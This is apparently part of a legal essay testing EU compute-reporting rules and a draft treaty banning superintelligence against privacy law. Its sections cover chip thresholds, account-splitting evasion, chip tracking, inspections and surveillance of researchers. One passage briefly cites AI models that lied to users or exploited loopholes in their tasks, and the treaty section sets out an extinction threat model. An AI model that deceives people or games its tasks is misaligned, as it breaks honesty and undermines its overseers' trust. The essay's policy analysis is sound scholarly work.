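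The fair balance step would probably favour the government. The report contains one total and a few business details about a customer that can spend millions, and it would hardly ever concern a private individual. The customer would mainly worry that competitors might learn the size of its training budget, which confidentiality rules can address. The harm would be greater if the cloud company had to cut customers off automatically, because a mistaken count could then stop legitimate work.

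The law would therefore have a good chance of surviving a court challenge, and a better chance in the version that lets customers show they have already notified the Commission.

### Counting everyone to find a few

Critics could still object that a threshold only limits who appears in the reports. To find a customer with 3,200 chips, the cloud company has to count every customer's chip-hours, including those of a student who rents one chip for an afternoon. They could cite *La Quadrature du Net*, where the Court treated automated scanning as an intrusion on every user.

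The government would answer that the company already counts every customer's chip-hours for billing. *VD and SR*, the insider-dealing case, gives this argument some support, because the Court objected to making companies keep extra records, not to a regulator's requests for existing ones. One can apply this distinction by asking which data the company would not keep without the reporting law.

| What a law might require | Would the company do it anyway? | What it adds for a small customer |
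|---|---|---|
| Count each customer's chip-hours | Yes, for billing | Almost nothing |
| Compare a 90-day total with a fixed limit | Not necessarily, but the bills contain the figures | One automatic calculation |
| Keep the times of every job for a year | Perhaps not for so long | A record of working habits |
| Check every customer's identity documents | Often not | A file of personal details |
| Compare owners and payment details across all accounts | Partly, to prevent fraud | Repeated examination of the customer's data |

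The first two rows look like ordinary billing with one extra calculation. When the customer is an individual, that calculation uses personal data, so the GDPR applies and the company needs a legal basis. But it would hardly count as blanket retention, because the law would not make the company keep anything new. In the third row, the company would keep a year of job timing records because the state required it, and could not justify them as billing records. Identity checks on all customers would be easier to justify, given the Strasbourg court's approval of SIM-card registration, but they are unnecessary for finding very large customers.

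No European court has drawn the line exactly here, but a cautious legislature could avoid most of the problem. A customer needs at least 3,200 H100s at some point to use 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so the law could tell cloud companies to calculate totals only for customers who had more than 1,000 chips at once. The student's use would then never be totalled. Cloud companies know the number of chips from the order, and according to Egan and Heim, customers who want thousands of chips usually have to request them in advance and negotiate with a sales team.

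A developer could get around this solution by opening several accounts. With 1,000 H100s in each, it would need only four. Some bank customers did something similar after American law made banks report cash transactions above $10,000. They began splitting their money into smaller amounts, which is known as structuring.

Egan and Heim want cloud companies to look for single customers posing as several, and to share information with each other. They mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing their full lists. This would protect the lists from competitors, but the companies would still be comparing customers on the state's behalf. If the law required this for every account, the objection about measuring everyone would apply more strongly. The requirement might also breach the Digital Services Act's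 ban on general monitoring.

The law could instead limit the comparison to accounts with more than 100 chips. A developer would then need at least 33 accounts below that level to hide a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it. If they are right, few innocent customers would fall in between, so the comparison would affect a small group. Storing names apart from usage totals would protect that group further.

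### Is training compute a good guide to danger?

The approach assumes that the amount of computing used in training is a useful guide to a model's risks. Ansari describes research by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways a developer can get advanced capabilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or using more computing when the finished model answers questions. Ansari suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26.

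Experiments support the general point. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a Qwen model with about four billion parameters that matched larger reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, after researchers changed how it combined its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Adding tools can also make a model more capable without further training.

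Goemans and colleagues want to add other rules but keep those for individual models, because the quality of the underlying model still matters. Ansari also considers thresholds useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look. The AI Act already works partly this way. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it is harmless.

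A court could still find the law suitable even if the threshold misses some dangerous models, which makes the law less useful. But if the threshold catches harmless customers, the law intrudes on them without good reason. This intrusion is minor for a large company that has to answer a letter and more serious for an individual. A crude threshold set high may therefore be easier to defend than a more accurate system that examines what everyone does.

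Governments that take this objection seriously could respond to the weaker link between training and danger by lowering the threshold, but that would bring in more harmless customers. They could also monitor how people use finished models, which Ansari notes would affect privacy much more directly. A third option is to keep the high threshold and test capabilities directly, which the AI Office can do under Article 92 without collecting data about a cloud company's other customers.

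## A treaty to ban superintelligence: its monitoring rules put to the test

The AI Act lets companies train models of any size, but above 10^25 FLOP they must notify the Commission and manage the risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wants governments to go much further. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues there published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty mentioned at the start. It would ban building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to control such a system and that it could wipe out humanity.

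The United States and China would lead the treaty through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring. No government has adopted the plan, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist. A European state that joined would have to pass laws requiring its companies, universities and researchers to comply, and people could challenge those laws in court.

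### The limits on training

The draft divides training runs into three bands. The last column applies the rate used earlier to 16 H100s.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 18 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 18 days to five years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | More than five years |

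Sixteen chips do 6.4×10^15 FLOP per second, so they need about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP. The ban starts at a hundred times that amount, 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days to reach the lower figure and two years to reach the higher one, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

These times are the reason for the treaty's other main limit, which would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) without monitoring. Larger clusters would have to be in declared facilities open to inspectors. A limit on cluster size cannot catch all training, because developers can spread it over smaller sites.

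A court would probably find the bands suitable, since the size of a training run still affects what a model can do. The middle band is harder to justify. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000, which a university department could afford. Before starting, the department would have to submit its code and give officials supervised access to all its training data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing.

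The draft treaty requires access logs and forbids inspectors from taking data away. But the data might include patients' records, and a court would ask why inspectors needed to see them for every small run. Inspectors could first check the code and the amount of computing, and look at the data only if something seemed wrong.

The Technical Body's director could also change the limits at once for 30 days if delay posed a security risk, after which the Council would have to agree. A run that was lawful when a researcher started it could become illegal the next day. A European law would need to require authorities to publish each change and give people time to stop before punishing them.

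### How courts treat a disputed catastrophe

A government defending such rules would have to show that the danger was more than speculation. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which a minority of respondents from top AI conferences (38%) saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks.

EU law handles disagreements of this kind with the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before scientists have settled whether it exists. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, set out the conditions for using it in *Pfizer* in 2002. Four years earlier, the EU had banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to people. Pfizer, the world's only producer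 of one of the drugs, virginiamycin, challenged the ban on it. The court upheld the ban, even though the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that raised the alarm, and thought the evidence did not justify a ban.

*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains that, under the court's ruling, authorities do not need conclusive proof but cannot rely on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". They must first get as thorough an assessment as possible from independent experts. If they reject the experts' advice, they must give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. Politicians then decide how much risk society should accept, and judges intervene only to correct an obvious error. The court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals,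 CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), adds that there must be some probability of harm and that authorities cannot insist on "zero risk".

Much of this favours a government worried about superintelligence. The court said that authorities need not wait for the harm to happen. It also gave weight to antibiotic resistance being virtually irreversible, and extinction would be completely irreversible. The government could also point to AI models that have lied to users or exploited loopholes in their tasks, which Scher and colleagues cite as signs that current training methods do not reliably produce the behaviour developers want. In *Pfizer*, a study on live rats similarly provided evidence that resistance could spread.

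The weak point is the step from misbehaving models to the death of everyone. A court would want more than a survey of what experts believe. It would want an independent scientific body to explain why they believe it and how the disaster could happen. The treaty's preamble would not help, because it states as fact that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". Scher and colleagues' main argument needs only a 10% chance of that outcome, which is much easier to defend.

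Under *Pfizer*, a government asks whether the evidence of a risk is good enough to act on, and then whether the particular measure goes too far. This is a better approach than multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the number of deaths. Even a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths, which would outweigh anyone's privacy and justify almost any surveillance, however small the chance that it would work.

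The antibiotic ban in *Pfizer* took a product away from a company but did not require anyone to be watched. The judges gave the EU broad discretion, whereas the Court of Justice reviews surveillance much more strictly. The judgment therefore supports a ban on very large training runs better than it supports monitoring individuals. The antibiotic ban was also an interim measure that the EU could reconsider after more research. The treaty would have no end date, although its members would review it every three years.

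Governments could also argue that they have a duty to protect life. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that it is unsettled whether such duties can ever require a state to adopt data retention, and that they would probably do so only in exceptional circumstances. One academic thinks that abandoning retention completely could breach the duty to protect life. Others reply that legislatures can choose from a wide range of methods and that there is little evidence that retention works. The same reply would apply to computing. A state that took the danger of superintelligence seriously might have to act, but it could choose safety tests or controls on chip sales over watching researchers. The 2020 ruling on Belgium's law showed that a duty to protect people does not exempt a measure from the proportionality test.

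### Finding the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it under monitoring. Officials could use sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews with technicians and undercover chip deals. The country would then give the Technical Body a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, updated at least every 90 days.

An appendix gives a slower timetable, in which officials register clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, 1,000 by day 10 and 100 by day 100. They would register clusters of 16 only in the second year, well after the treaty's deadline.

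The register suits the aim and reveals little about anyone's private life, since very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. It is less clear that such a low limit is necessary. At the rate used earlier, a developer would need about 80 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP within a year, so a court could ask why the state had to register a laboratory with 20. The government's best answer is that a secret project might run for several years, and that the same amount of computing will produce a more capable model later.

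One of the search methods goes further than the register. From the first day, any chip that received a performance or security update would also have to accept location tracking. Read literally, this covers a researcher with one chip at home, although under the timetable officials would never register single chips. The researcher would have to reveal a home address or go without security fixes. Unlike the Austrian electricity meters, these chips would probably report over the internet, so the ePrivacy Directive's consent rule might apply too. Tracking single chips would almost certainly fail the necessity step, since finding them isn't necessary for the treaty to work. A law could avoid the problem by requiring tracking only for chips in large clusters.

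### Checking what the chips do

Inside a declared facility, the Technical Body could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It could also require operators to declare their jobs, then have some of them rerun to check the declarations. Chips whose use nobody could verify would have to be switched off.

A camera filming chips reveals almost nothing about the customers using them, but rerunning a customer's job can reveal a great deal. Repeating a sample of a chatbot's work, for example, would require the questions people had asked it. Scher and colleagues say the methods should keep sensitive user data from the inspectors and be narrow "when possible", but they leave the details to the Technical Body. A European court would expect the law itself to protect those conversations.

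The draft also includes a less intrusive method. With 2025 techniques, training needs far faster connections between chips than inference does. A data centre with slow cables could therefore keep running existing models but would struggle to train large new ones, and inspectors would not have to examine customers' work. If this worked nearly as well as rerunning jobs, a court would ask why inspectors also needed to rerun them. The government would have to show that developers could get round the slow cables.

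*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most, such as tamper-resistant counters on chips, are also the least mature. It cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. It also reports that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Until the counters are ready, a treaty would have to rely mainly on inspectors inside data centres. This is more intrusive and, as the Italian tax cases show, requires limits on each visit. A court might accept it for a few years if the law required inspectors to withdraw once the counters worked. Scher and colleagues expect better hardware to reduce the number of inspections.

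The treaty focuses on training because, in August 2025, its drafters thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence research themselves. Any government considering the treaty now would have to test that assumption again. If trained models can do such research, inspectors need to know what people are asking them to do, and monitoring shifts from buildings to individual users. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on inference would be more invasive, and use this as an argument for stopping early.

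### Why the limit would not stay at 16 chips

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that the amount needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. To keep the same models out of reach, the treaty would have to lower its limits at the same rate. After *t* years, the limit on unmonitored chips would be:

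16 ÷ 3^*t*

| Years after the start | Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100-equivalents | Training ban starts at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 10^24 FLOP |
| 1 | 5.3 | 3.3×10^23 FLOP |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.1×10^23 FLOP |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.7×10^22 FLOP |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2×10^22 FLOP |

The limit drops below one chip after about two and a half years. By the fourth year it would be a fifth of an H100, which a powerful gaming computer could reach, and the ban would start at roughly the level where monitoring starts today.

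This would change the legal character of the monitoring even if only one number in the law were different. A limit of 16 chips affects organisations with expensive equipment, but a limit of 0.2 could affect millions of homes, almost none of them connected with a dangerous project. That would repeat the main fault of the Data Retention Directive. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". This is one reason they want to restrict research that reduces the computing power needed for training.

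The threefold figure covers a period when researchers could work and publish freely, so progress should be slower under a ban. Progress can also come in jumps. The same study estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

Slowing progress might not be enough for a halt lasting decades. If the computing needed fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, the limit would still drop below one chip after about 15 years. To keep it above one chip for 30 years, the yearly improvement would have to stay below about 10%. A European law could protect people's homes by setting a minimum for the limit. But if research continued in secret, that minimum would eventually make the ban ineffective.

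### Watching the researchers

The treaty would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train AI outside monitored facilities, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Countries would have to ban funding, teaching or publishing research on the most sensitive topics.

Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in related fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones, and the interviewee's own government could supervise the interview. Officials could also monitor where these people worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

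The number of people affected would depend on what counted as a related field. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. A law covering senior staff at companies that train the largest models would have a clear link to its aim, but a law covering everyone who had attended a conference would include students who had never trained a large model.

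Even the narrow version would be a serious intrusion. The Court of Justice has allowed states to target people because of past convictions or current investigations, but these researchers would come under suspicion because of work that was legal when they did it. Article 13 of the Charter also protects scientific research, and a ban on publishing would restrict freedom of expression. The draft has no rule on whether a researcher could refuse to answer questions. Since the answers could lead to punishment, a European law would have to respect the right not to incriminate oneself.

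The monitoring would help enforce the research ban, though imperfectly. Scher and colleagues accept that a new approach to AI might need only a few people with ordinary computers, and such a group would be hard to find. In judging necessity, a court could look at a precedent they cite, the International Science and Technology Center, which was founded in 1994 and tried to stop Soviet nuclear scientists from helping other countries build weapons by keeping them employed on peaceful projects. Paying AI researchers to do permitted work, and protecting those who report violations, would be much less intrusive than following their careers. The government would have to explain why that was not enough. Even if it could, an annual declaration of employer and research topic would be easier to defend than continuous monitoring.

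Scher and colleagues in effect propose monitoring thousands of researchers to avoid monitoring millions of computers. This affects far fewer people but intrudes more on each of them. A court would have to weigh that greater intrusion separately, and could not accept it just because monitoring everyone would be worse.

### The charge of authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that centralises AI chips, monitors training and tracks researchers, but they argue that the alternative is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight and few ways to remove them. A halt, they argue, would give societies time to build institutions that could control superintelligence. They add that the United States already conducts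 extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear sites, and that narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse.

The point about concentrated power is serious, and a government could use it to show that the treaty protects democracy as well as lives. But it only supports having the treaty over having none, whereas the necessity step compares each monitoring rule with a milder rule that would serve the same aim. Someone could agree that superintelligence threatens freedom and still object to tracking a single chip in a researcher's flat. The American precedents show that such powers are feasible, but they would have little influence on the EU court in Luxembourg. The safeguards matter more, and the draft is vague about them. The draft gives the two leading governments control over the system but doesn't create a court where a researcher could challenge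 an interview or a company could challenge an inspection, which a European law would have to do.

### Could a treaty escape review?

An international treaty requiring the monitoring would probably not shield it from review by EU judges. In *Kadi* (2008), the Court of Justice annulled an EU regulation that froze Yassin Abdullah Kadi's funds to carry out UN Security Council resolutions against people linked to al-Qaeda. The Court's press release, *The Court annuls the Council regulation freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat's funds* (2008), says that EU judges could review the regulation even though it gave effect to UN resolutions, and that it infringed Kadi's fundamental rights. *Terrorism and the ECJ*, by Tridimas, explains that such resolutions bind states in international law but cannot take precedence over the EU's own standards for fundamental rights. A treaty on AI is unlikely to override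 those standards either, because few international obligations are stronger than a Security Council resolution.

*Kadi* does not release a state from its promises to other countries, however. If a court struck down a monitoring law, complying with the Charter could put the state in breach of the treaty. The Executive Council could then call for sanctions. If there were credible evidence that someone in the country was working towards superintelligence, other members could use cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes.

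It would be safer to settle the question before joining. A member state, the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court of Justice whether an agreement that the EU plans to conclude is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the agreement cannot enter into force unless its parties amend it or the member states revise the EU treaties. The Court first used this procedure to check a draft agreement against the Charter in *Opinion 1/15* (2017), which concerned a plan to send Canada data on all air passengers from the EU. It ruled that the EU could not conclude the agreement as it stood.

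In its opinion, the Court did accept the transfer of all passengers' data to Canada, because everyone entering the country had to go through border checks and the data made those checks faster and more effective. But once passengers had left, Canada could keep data only on those linked by objective evidence to a risk of terrorism or serious crime. A government could argue that a large AI cluster is like a border, where everyone who wants to enter must accept a check. By the same reasoning, it would have to delete the personal details of owners who gave up their chips, unless there was evidence of a continuing risk.

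The Court also said that Canada could pass the data to another country's authorities only if that country had an equivalent agreement with the EU or the Commission had approved it by a decision. The AI treaty has almost the opposite rule. The Technical Body would give the United States and China everything it received, and could not "filter or withhold" anything. For chip counts, this would mostly affect business secrecy and national security. But the rule could also cover interviews with researchers and, read literally, reports from whistleblowers. China could then receive a Chinese engineer's report of a secret data centre, even though another article is meant to protect whistleblowers' identities.

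This clause is probably the least likely to survive review by the EU's Court of Justice. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Sweden partly because its law did not require officials to consider privacy before sharing material abroad. The drafters could let a European body remove personal details before passing anything on. But Scher and colleagues believe that the United States and China would each insist on checking compliance themselves, and either might suspect Europe of using the removals to hide something.

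Member states could instead join the treaty individually, without the EU. The Court of Justice might then be unable to examine the treaty in advance, but it could still review any national law that made cloud companies keep personal data.
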